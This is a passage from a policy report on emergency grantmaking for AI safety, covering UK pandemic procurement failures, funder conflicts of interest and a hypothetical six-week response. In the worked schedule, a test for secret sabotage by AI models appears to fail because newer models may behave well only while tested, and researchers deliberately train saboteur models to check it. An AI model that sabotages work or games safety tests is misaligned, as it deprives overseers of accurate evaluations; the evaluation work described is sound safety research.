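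Officials assumed that a credible referrer meant a credible supplier, but nearly two-thirds of the people who referred winning suppliers had done no checks on them. More than half of these referrers got in touch to ask about progress. In April, the lane's manager suggested that when offers were equal, "some weighting to the VIP is helpful". The technical team rejected the idea, and he later told the inquiry that he had been wrong.

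At first only senior officials, ministers and their advisers knew about the lane, so suppliers with friends in government were more likely to get in. Of the 36 people who referred winning suppliers, 15 had connections to the governing Conservative Party and none to any other party. Labour and Liberal Democrat politicians also referred suppliers, but none of those suppliers won contracts.

*Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, first showed how much the high-priority lane mattered. Hallett's later figures differ slightly because officials have since corrected their records.

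| | High-priority lane | Ordinary route | Lane's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Audit Office, 2020 | 47 of 493 suppliers won contracts (9.5%) | 104 of 14,892 (0.7%) | About 14 times |
| Hallett, 2026 | 54 of 430 (12.6%) | 160 of 15,194 (1.1%) | About 12 times |

The contracts don't support the claim, made by officials who ran the lane, that its offers were larger and better, which could have explained the gap. The department bought directly from manufacturers in 11% of lane contracts and 28% of the others. Lane contracts also had higher average prices and more performance problems. Hallett warns that the data are incomplete, and part of the price difference may come from lane contracts being signed earlier, in a more desperate market. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the management of PPE contracts* (2022) found that 53% of lane suppliers delivered some items unsuitable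 for front-line use. The department signed 46 of the 115 lane contracts before it had full checks on suppliers in place.

The lane also delayed other offers. Some of the most experienced buyers worked on it, and an internal update in April 2020 warned that VIP cases were "obstructing progress of more viable opportunities".

Hallett found no evidence of corruption or cronyism in the final decisions. The National Audit Office found that ministers with possible conflicts of interest in the contracts it examined had declared their interests properly and had apparently played no part in the decisions. The unfairness came earlier, when staff chose whose offers to deal with first, so rules that applied only to the final decision would not have covered it.

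Two campaign groups, Good Law Project and EveryDoctor, challenged nine contracts with three suppliers in the High Court. In January 2022 the judge ruled that the lane was unlawful because it breached the duty to treat suppliers equally. But she thought the same companies would probably have won anyway, and made no formal declaration, as Local Government Lawyer (2022) reported. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that she also found the awards rational and the checks on the suppliers sufficient. These findings are compatible with the lane's large advantage, because the case was about companies that had won, and their files can't show whether a better offer was still waiting in the ordinary queue.

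Getting money back has been slow. PPE Medpro won its first contract, for masks, through the lane after a Conservative member of the House of Lords recommended it. In October 2025 the High Court ordered the company to repay £122 million plus interest over a different contract, because it couldn't prove that its surgical gowns had been properly sterilised. The company held less than £1 million and went into liquidation that December. By June 2026 the liquidators were suing six people and five companies linked to it, and a criminal investigation was continuing (Jones, 2026, *Mone and Barrowman sued personally as liquidators chase PPE Medpro millions*).

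Across all its pandemic spending, the government lost £10.91 billion to fraud and error and has recovered £1.79 billion, or 16%, according to Parallel Parliament's *Covid Counter-Fraud Commissioner* (2025). Most of the losses had nothing to do with the lane. A research funder should expect to recover an even smaller share, since a team spends its grant on salaries and computing and has nothing left to return.

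### Who steers AI safety money

Some people worry that captured AI safety funding would be used to protect AI companies, while others worry that it would be used to exaggerate the dangers of AI.

The first worry is that some donors have a financial stake in AI companies. AI shareholders already fund the field, and Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Critics expect these donors to share the companies' view that technical research can make advanced AI safe while development continues. They fear that campaigns for a halt or strict legal limits will get little money, and that researchers who need another grant will avoid embarrassing the companies. A donor with $1 billion in a company's shares would lose $50 million if a finding cut the price by 5%, which is five times the cost of the research response in the earlier example.

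The evidence that this has already biased research is thin. Technical research may be the right thing to fund whoever pays for it. Individual donors can also support political campaigns, which American private foundations can't do. METR criticised Anthropic's monitoring despite depending on the company for access to internal data. Redwood's investigation of OpenAI is weaker evidence of independence, because the main donor behind Redwood's largest known grants invested early in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, and could benefit from OpenAI's troubles. Nothing suggests that this affected the findings. The OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, to its board in September 2026. His presence may help, though one director can't guarantee how staff will choose grants.

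The opposite worry is that a few rich people have paid for a movement that treats human extinction as the main problem with AI. Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the field's money, and at the start of 2025 many safety organisations reportedly got about 80% of their budgets from it. The main funders broadly share a concern about losing control of advanced AI. Coefficient Giving's main donors had also stopped funding some kinds of work, including that of many Republican-leaning think tanks. In October 2023 Politico reported that the foundation was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would distract lawmakers from harms AI was already causing and favour rules that suited the largest companies.

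Defenders answer that concern about AI risk doesn't depend on the donors. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But the non-profit that organised the statement had received money from Coefficient Giving, and a sceptic can see the signatures of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as marketing. Defenders also point out that the other side has money. Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to strict state AI laws, started in 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million, some from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president. And Coefficient Giving has itself asked for more independent funders who would make different bets.

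Both worries could be right, because a fund might overstate distant dangers and still go easy on a particular company. A rapid fund can avoid part of the dispute by paying for answers to questions that both sides accept, such as what the agents did at Hugging Face and whether other models would do the same. It should also promise in advance to publish reassuring results as prominently as alarming ones. If it funds ten replications and publicises only the three that found something frightening, critics who say it exaggerates the danger will have a strong case, as will those who say it favours companies if it delays those three at a company's request.

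### When the company responsible pays for the response

A company whose AI system causes a shock is often the fastest source of help because it has the money and the evidence, and many people would say it should pay for the repair. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave investigators credits and then promised $1 billion to defenders, mostly as subsidised use of its own models.

A company that pays for an investigation into itself can also choose the investigators. METR and Redwood protected themselves by taking no payment and publishing their own report. Another company might pick investigators who hope to get more work from it and so have a reason to be lenient.

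Credits also favour responses that use the product they buy. They don't pay wages, and a researcher who thinks water utilities should run fewer AI agents has no use for them. Recipients may build their procedures around the product and then have to pay for it when the credits run out.

Researchers sometimes need credits for a particular company's products. A team studying how OpenAI's agents behave, for example, has to run OpenAI's models. To judge whether credits are useful, a funder can ask whether the team would still choose the product if it had the same sum in cash. If not, the funder should ask the company for cash or for credits that recipients can spend with any provider.

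Ideally, an independent fund would choose the investigators and decide when to publish, while the company would supply logs, access and money. Companies should pay a flat yearly fee, because charging them for each incident they disclosed would give them a reason to disclose less. Disclosure can be voluntary, as OpenAI's was in July. Five companies paying $2 million each would raise $10 million a year, enough for one shock in the earlier example.

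Companies may refuse to pay into a fund that could investigate them. The fund could still accept voluntary donations from a company after an incident, provided the fund has already approved the grants and the company has no say in them. The company can take credit for the donation.

### Eight safeguards as procedures

**Recusal** means that a person with a conflict of interest takes no part in a decision. The British case shows that this must include the early stages. A recused person shouldn't see the proposals, suggest reviewers or ask staff how an application is going. The rules should name the conflicts in advance:

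- shares, or pledges of shares, in the company concerned or a direct rival
- a job there in the past two years, for the person or a close relative
- an applicant whom the person has employed, advised or published with in the past three years

In a small field, many decision-makers will have conflicts of interest. If each has a conflict in 30% of cases and can be reached on 80% of days, the three-person trigger panel proposed earlier would have two members free to act only 59% of the time. A pool of six would have two free members 94% of the time, and a pool of eight 98%. If the only specialist has a conflict, the other members can send that person factual questions and keep the written answers.

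Published declarations let outsiders check that people with conflicts of interest stepped aside. Those who decide on grants should list their employers, shares in AI companies, pledges and main sources of income before any emergency, and update the list twice a year. Staff also need to record who recommended each application, which British officials didn't always do. The fund can publish the referrer's name with the award.

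**Decision-makers from rival institutions** are less likely to share friends and blind spots. The fund should check where each institution's money comes from, because two think tanks that depend on the same foundation's grants are not really rivals. Employees of a competing AI company would be a poor choice, since they would gain from a harsh verdict on the company being judged. At least one person in the pool should doubt that extinction is the most important AI risk, and at least one should think that AI companies are moving recklessly.

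**Open criteria** can fit on one page, which the fund publishes in a quiet month. Staff may still prioritize some applications, but by criteria any applicant could meet, such as having a team ready to start. Hallett recommends that officials assess every offer by objective criteria and keep no special lane. She also suggests that anyone who writes to a politician get a standard reply directing them to the common portal. A grantmaker who receives a proposal from a friend can send a similar reply. Regranting deliberately relies on people's contacts, so regrantors should at least declare their ties to recipients.

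**A quota for unknown applicants** works best when it applies to reading time, because a quota of grants could force staff to fund weak projects. An applicant counts as unknown if no decider has funded, employed or published with them. In the earlier example, staff could read 30 randomly chosen applications from strangers and ten from people they know. Familiar applicants would then be three times as likely as strangers to have their applications read, down from nine times. If familiar applicants were twice as likely to deserve a grant, staff would find five good projects on average instead of six. If they were no more likely to deserve one, the quota wouldn't change the average.

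Each emergency power needs its own end date, because a 90-day limit on the emergency as a whole is too long for some exemptions. A fund might allow itself to make awards without an open call for 14 days and to wait up to 30 days before publishing an award. Exceptions continue after the need for them has passed if nobody ends them. In England, the department missed the 30-day publication deadline for 504 of the 535 directly awarded equipment contracts it signed up to 7 October 2020, though it had largely stopped buying by July. In January 2021 the minister responsible for public spending was still complaining of last-minute requests. The fund's board should decide on any renewal, because the panel that uses the powers will usually find a reason to keep them.

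**An outside audit** exposed the lane's success rates six months after it closed. No public auditor examines a private foundation's choices in this way, so a fund has to hire its own before the emergency, on a contract that donors can't cancel. The auditor needs a log of when each application arrived, who referred it, when staff first read it, who decided on it and the outcome. Four grants are too few to compare success rates usefully, but 200 applications are enough to show whether staff read strangers' proposals as often as their friends'.

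**A ban on donors choosing individual grants** would still let them set the total and the broad subject before a shock and read the results afterwards, but they shouldn't see the list of applicants. Some donors, especially those who know the field well, will dislike this and may give less. Donors who want to choose projects can do so through Lightcone Commons or their own foundations. The ban does little if a donor can threaten not to refill the reserve, so the fund should ask for several years' money at once.

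All but one of these can operate in full during a 48-hour decision, if the fund has prepared.

| Safeguard | Before any emergency | During the 48 hours | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal | Recruit six to eight deciders | Minutes, to check names | Auditor reviews who stepped aside |
| Declarations | Publish the register | Minutes, to add new interests | Publish referrers with awards |
| Rival institutions | Balance the pool | No extra time | Replace people whose funding has changed |
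| Open criteria | Publish one page | No extra time | Publish reasons for awards |
| Quota for unknown applicants | Tell groups outside the usual circle how to apply | An hour, to draw the sample | Hold a later deadline |
| Lapse of powers | Write the end dates | No extra time | Board decides on renewal |
| Outside audit | Hire the auditor | Keep the log | Carry out the audit |
| Ban on donor choice | Put it in the gift agreement | No extra time | Report to donors |

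Reserving a quota of reading time for applicants the fund doesn't know helps only those who apply at once. People already in touch with the fund will hear about an emergency call within an hour, but others may take a week. The fund should therefore keep the 48-hour grants small and hold most of the money until the later deadline.

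## A worked schedule for the first six weeks

Suppose a foundation holds $20 million in reserve, and a non-profit evaluator finds an apparent fault in a test that most leading developers use to learn whether a model would secretly sabotage its work. To check the test, the evaluator deliberately trains copies of a model to commit sabotage and counts how many the test catches. Last year the test caught 34 out of 40, but with this year's models it catches nine. Either newer models have learned to behave during the test, or the evaluator has made a mistake.

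In this imaginary case, the foundation is well prepared. It has a pool of eight people who can declare an emergency, standby contracts with ten research teams, and access agreements with the main developers. It plans to award $2 million in the first three days, $6 million more by the end of week two, and the remaining $12 million by the end of week six.

### Days 0 to 3: $2 million

The evaluator notices the fault on a Monday, spends a week checking its work, and calls the foundation the next Monday, which is day 0. The staff member on duty sends the results to a trusted reader, and by the afternoon the reader thinks the fault is probably real. One panel member then releases $500,000, the most that anyone can release alone. Three standby teams get $100,000 each to repeat the experiment on models from different developers, and the remaining $200,000 pays for computing power. Each team will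 get another $200,000 when it delivers a result. Training models to misbehave is hazardous, but a security specialist approved the method when the teams signed their contracts, so nobody needs to review it now.

On Tuesday two panel members declare an emergency, which raises the limit to $2 million. Staff tell the board, the developers concerned, the government's AI security institute and the three largest other funders, and ask the funders what they are already supporting. A dissenter looks for reasons to doubt the evaluator and asks the teams to check how it scored very long answers. Staff also learn that one standby team lost its only specialist in October and told nobody, so they cancel its payment and call the next team on the list, which begins a day late.

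By Thursday, staff have awarded the rest of the $2 million:

- $600,000 for the replication teams' second payments
- $400,000 for four regrantors, who look for people the foundation doesn't know
- $300,000 for a team to trace every published safety claim that relied on the test
- $200,000 for five small grants through a 48-hour call

Ninety people apply. Staff have time to read 40 applications, and they choose 30 of those at random from applicants they don't know.

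Staff also turn down a fourth team that wants to run the same replication, and offer it the job of tracing safety claims instead. They reject a request from a respected charity whose ordinary grant has run out, because its need is unrelated to the alarm. One developer offers to pay for all the replications if it can choose the teams. Staff decline the money and ask the developer for access to its newest model.

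### Days 4 to 14: $6 million

Staff open the next call on Friday, day 4, before anyone knows whether the alarm is real. If it's false, applicants will have wasted their time, so staff keep the form to two pages and state on it that the money depends on the replications. By the following Tuesday, 150 teams have applied.

On day 7, a panel member who helped declare the emergency discloses a conflict of interest. Until last year she advised a company that makes monitoring software, and it has now applied for funding. The rules bar her from the case, so another member of the pool replaces her. Two members with no connection to any applicant vote on the declaration again, because a company that sells monitoring gains from an emergency about sabotage. Existing grants continue during the second vote, which confirms the declaration. The company's proposal goes to two outside reviewers, who are told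 about the connection before they start reading.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *AI Security Priorities*, because some of them work for companies that could profit from the paper's recommendations. They disclosed this, and independent reviewers received the disclosure before judging whether the recommendations favoured those companies.

The replication teams report on day 9. The test catches 8 and 11 of the 40 saboteurs in newer models from two developers, and 33 in an older model from a third. The fault is real, but it seems to affect only newer models. The next day, two panel members release the $6 million.

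Five readers have already started on the proposals. Two of them read each one for 15 minutes, which takes 75 hours in all, or two working days for the group. Duplicate checks, the dissenter's comments and security review fill the rest of the week. The security specialist rejects a plan to publish a recipe for training models that pass every known safety test. On day 14 the foundation makes ten awards:

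- four of $500,000 to retest models that developers have already released
- four of $550,000 to watch for sabotage in models that businesses are using
- two of $900,000 to build a replacement test

Each team gets $200,000 immediately and the rest after a check in week six. The monitoring company wins one of the awards, on condition that anyone may use what it builds. The public register names the panel member who referred the company.

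### Weeks three to six: $12 million

The last stage pays for large awards, so the foundation asks for full applications and uses external peer review. The call opens on day 14 and closes on day 28, with 12 applications. Three reviewers spend five hours on each application, or 180 hours in total, and the foundation pays six experts to finish the reviews in one week. They turn down a laboratory that asked for the whole $12 million, because its single approach might fail. The board approves three awards of $4 million each on day 37. Staff drafted the contracts during the review, so each winner has its first $1 million by day 42.

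In the same week, staff stop one of the two replacement tests before its second payment. The team hoped to detect sabotage from activity inside the model. It had agreed to catch at least 12 of 20 saboteurs while wrongly flagging no more than four of 20 normal models. The method catches 14 but flags 13 normal models, which makes it almost useless. The team asks for two more weeks. Staff refuse because the result is so far from the target, and withhold $700,000. They give the team $100,000 to write up the failure and look for other work.

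| Stage | Approved | Paid by day 42 | Promised but unpaid | Back in the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 0 to 3 | $2 million | $2 million | 0 | 0 |
| Days 4 to 14 | $6 million | $5.4 million | 0 | $0.6 million |
| Weeks three to six | $12 million | $3 million | $9 million | 0 |
| Total | $20 million | $10.4 million | $9 million | $0.6 million |

The foundation now has almost nothing left for another shock. On day 14, before anyone applies for the large awards, the panel should ask the board when it can refill the reserve. If the refill is more than a few months away, the foundation should make two large awards instead of three and keep $4 million.

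### If the alarm proves false in week two

Now suppose all three replication teams find that the test still catches 33 to 35 of the 40 saboteurs. One team, following up the dissenter's question, discovers that the evaluator's scoring program cut off long answers, so the evaluator never saw much of the sabotage that the test had caught. The panel ends the emergency on day 10 and releases no more money.

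By then the foundation has spent about $1 million:

| Item | Awarded | Spent if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Replication teams | $900,000 | $450,000, including $50,000 each to publish their results |
| Computing power | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Tracing safety claims | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Regrantors | $400,000 | $150,000 |
| Small grants | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Applicants also lose time. If each of the 150 proposals took six hours, applicants spent 900 hours on a call that funded nobody. Staff should tell them the same day and, with their permission, send the best ideas to other funders.

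If 32% of alarms are real, as in the earlier example, there are about two false alarms for every real one. For each real shock, the foundation then spends about $2 million on false alarms, a tenth of what it spends on the shock itself. Finding the mistake a week later, after the first payments of the next stage, could have cost up to $4 million.

The foundation publishes the reassuring result, as it promised before the emergency. It should also stay on good terms with the evaluator, because an evaluator that expects blame for an honest mistake will probably spend longer checking before it calls anyone next time.

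### A timetable from vaccine development

A funder could model its timetable on the 100 Days Mission, an international effort to have a vaccine ready for first use within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) allows developers about 30 days to adapt a prototype vaccine made for a related virus and produce the first batches, about 60 days to test it in a growing group of people, and about ten days to apply for emergency approval, initially only for those at highest risk.

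The quickest COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days, and CEPI's default goal is 100. CEPI estimated that combining every developer's best methods would cut the time only to between 250 and 300 days. The rest of the reduction has to come from preparation, including prototypes for each family of viruses, trial sites and factories ready to start, and faster ways to measure the body's immune response. Developers reassess the 100-day goal as they learn more about the outbreak.

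In January 2026, the *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* from IPPS, the secretariat that tracks the Mission, judged that the Mission's target was still out of reach in many areas and that the systems for rapid activation were under-tested. A real test came that May, when Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the Ebola virus, spread in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May.

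Preparation helped at the start. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) reports that CEPI activated six networks within three days, covering laboratories, manufacturing, clinical trials and regulation. CEPI (2026) announced its first vaccine awards on day 15. CEPI's *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission* (2026) reports that more than $60 million had been invested by then. By day 79, two vaccines had reached human trials.

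The later stages were much slower. On day 100, no vaccine had been approved and CEPI needed another $128 million (Lurie and Kelland, *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, 2026). The first vaccine designed for the virus did not enter efficacy testing until 30 November, day 197, when regulators had still approved none (CEPI, *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC*, 2026). By then the DRC had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths.

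Some of the delays in the Ebola outbreak would be familiar to an AI safety funder. According to IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026), the most widely used frontline test detects the Zaire type of ebolavirus but not Bundibugyo, and this delayed confirming and isolating patients at the start of the outbreak. Laboratories had the materials to measure immune responses, but nobody had settled the agreements for moving samples across borders. Similarly, an AI safety team with money and staff may have to wait for access to a model.

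IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock* (2026) reports that WHO's advisers recommended a late-stage trial of an existing Ebola vaccine on 31 July, reversing their May position, because new data suggested it might offer some protection. An AI safety panel should therefore set dates for reconsidering applications it has rejected, as well as for stopping grants.

New recipients came late too. CEPI's first awards went to three long-standing partners. Its fifth vaccine award, of up to $16.5 million, went to the Egyptian company Minapharm on day 102 (CEPI, *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials*, 2026). Starting with familiar partners probably saved time, but a funder with only one round would never reach new ones.

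A funder could copy three parts of the Mission. First, it could pay a team to maintain a library of sabotaging models for each widely used safety test, much as CEPI wants a prototype vaccine for each virus family, so that replication could start within hours. Second, it could set day 100 as the default date for a repaired test, and let developers use the test first on the most dangerous models while researchers keep checking it. Third, it could publish its progress every 15 days, as IPPS did during the outbreak. IPPS closes at the end of February 2027 and has to hand over its tracking, so the funder should give the job of tracking and publishing progress to an organisation that will outlast the emergency.

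### Rehearsing the decisions

The team that had lost its specialist delayed the imaginary foundation by a day. A phone call in a quiet month would have revealed the problem. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* found that many organisations have plans for AI incidents but haven't tested them. Staff forget their training, or the procedures go out of date as AI improves. Aviation and nuclear power, by contrast, require regular exercises.

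The cheapest kind of exercise is a tabletop exercise, in which small groups work through a crisis and decide what to do under time pressure. Borchers (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, notes that tabletop exercises need much less equipment than technical simulations and also suit people in less technical jobs, so they are a good choice for a grant panel, whose members include lawyers and finance staff.

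Governments already run table-top exercises for AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers while criminals exploited FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the government. In *Responding to the Unknown*, from the American think tank IST, participants had to act on ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, which is closer to what a grant panel would face.

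These scenarios are about government decisions, so a funder would need to write its own about funding. The exercise could take twelve people half a day, or 48 person-hours. In the first round, an evaluator calls at five on a Friday, while one panel member is on a plane, and an hour later a donor rings to recommend a team. In the next round, two replications disagree and the bank holds up an overseas payment. The panel has to decide each time, and someone records how long it took and which rules people couldn't find.

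Staff should also send each standby team a real payment of one dollar, because talking through a bank transfer won't reveal a wrong account number. They should then correct the written procedures within a week. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, plans something similar on a larger scale. It will put lessons from two exercises into a guide to handling AI security incidents with companies, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. In Gekker and colleagues' consultation with more than 20 leaders and experts, such guides ranked third for cost-effectiveness among priorities for AI security.

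### Planning for other alarms

A rehearsal covers one scenario, and the next emergency probably won't match it. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that governments should ask what they must be able to do across many different AI crises, rather than plan mainly for the most likely ones.

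In their method, planners first build a varied set of scenarios by choosing three yes-or-no features, such as whether anybody intended the harm, and writing a scenario for each of the eight combinations. They do this separately for four types of threat, including loss of control and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each scenario, they then rate each ability a government might need on whether it applies, whether officials could use it in time without special preparation, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work, and what damage it might do. Finally, planners pick a rule for setting priorities, such as favouring abilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire.

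Mengesha and colleagues tried this on 13 of 65 abilities, with at most two ratings each, so the results only illustrate the method. Most of the abilities could not have been used in time without preparation. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so the response could fail if any one of them were missing. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the ranking rules. If that holds up, governments could start preparing before they agree on which risks matter most.

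A foundation could do a small version of this exercise in a day. It might build eight scenarios from three questions: whether the evidence is public, whether the problem affects one developer or several, and whether experienced researchers already exist. Being able to pay a team within a day would help in all eight. Trusted readers would help only in the four where the evidence is secret, but nobody else could do their job in those cases. The foundation would set up fast payments first if it wants the widest benefit, or recruit readers first if it most fears being unable to act.

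### Numbers to track

The foundation should decide what to measure before an emergency, so that it can't later choose the figures that flatter it. The results for the imaginary case would look like this:

| Measure | Result | What would be worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Days from event to usable money | 37, averaged over every dollar awarded | A rise from one emergency to the next |
| Share of awards stopped at a check | 1 of 14 (7%) | None over several emergencies |
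| Share to first-time recipients | 47% of awards, about 10% of the money | A fall in either figure |
| Cost of a false alarm | About $1 million | Later stages paid before replication |
| Conflicts found after someone had voted | 1 | The same kind of conflict twice |
| Choices an ordinary panel would reverse | Unknown until the later review | More than two ordinary panels would reverse of each other's |

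The money reached teams in three stages, 3, 14 and 42 days after the evaluator's phone call. The average delay, weighted by the sums involved, was 30 days. The evaluator had already known about the fault for a week before calling, so the full delay averaged 37 days.

The share of awards stopped is based on only the 14 that reached a second payment or a formal check. If 30% of hurried projects had a fatal flaw, as in the earlier example, staff would have stopped about four of the 14. Stopping only one may mean that the foundation chose well or that its checks were too lenient. The later review of a sample of decisions would help show which explanation is right.

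The foundation should report first-time recipients' share of both the number of awards and the money. Suppose 18 of the 38 awards, counting the regrantors' 16 small grants, went to people the foundation had never funded. That is nearly half the awards but only about $2.1 million of the $20 million, and none of the three largest awards went to a newcomer. If the same thing happened in the next emergency, the foundation could set aside one large award for a team it has never funded, with a later deadline to give the team time to prepare.
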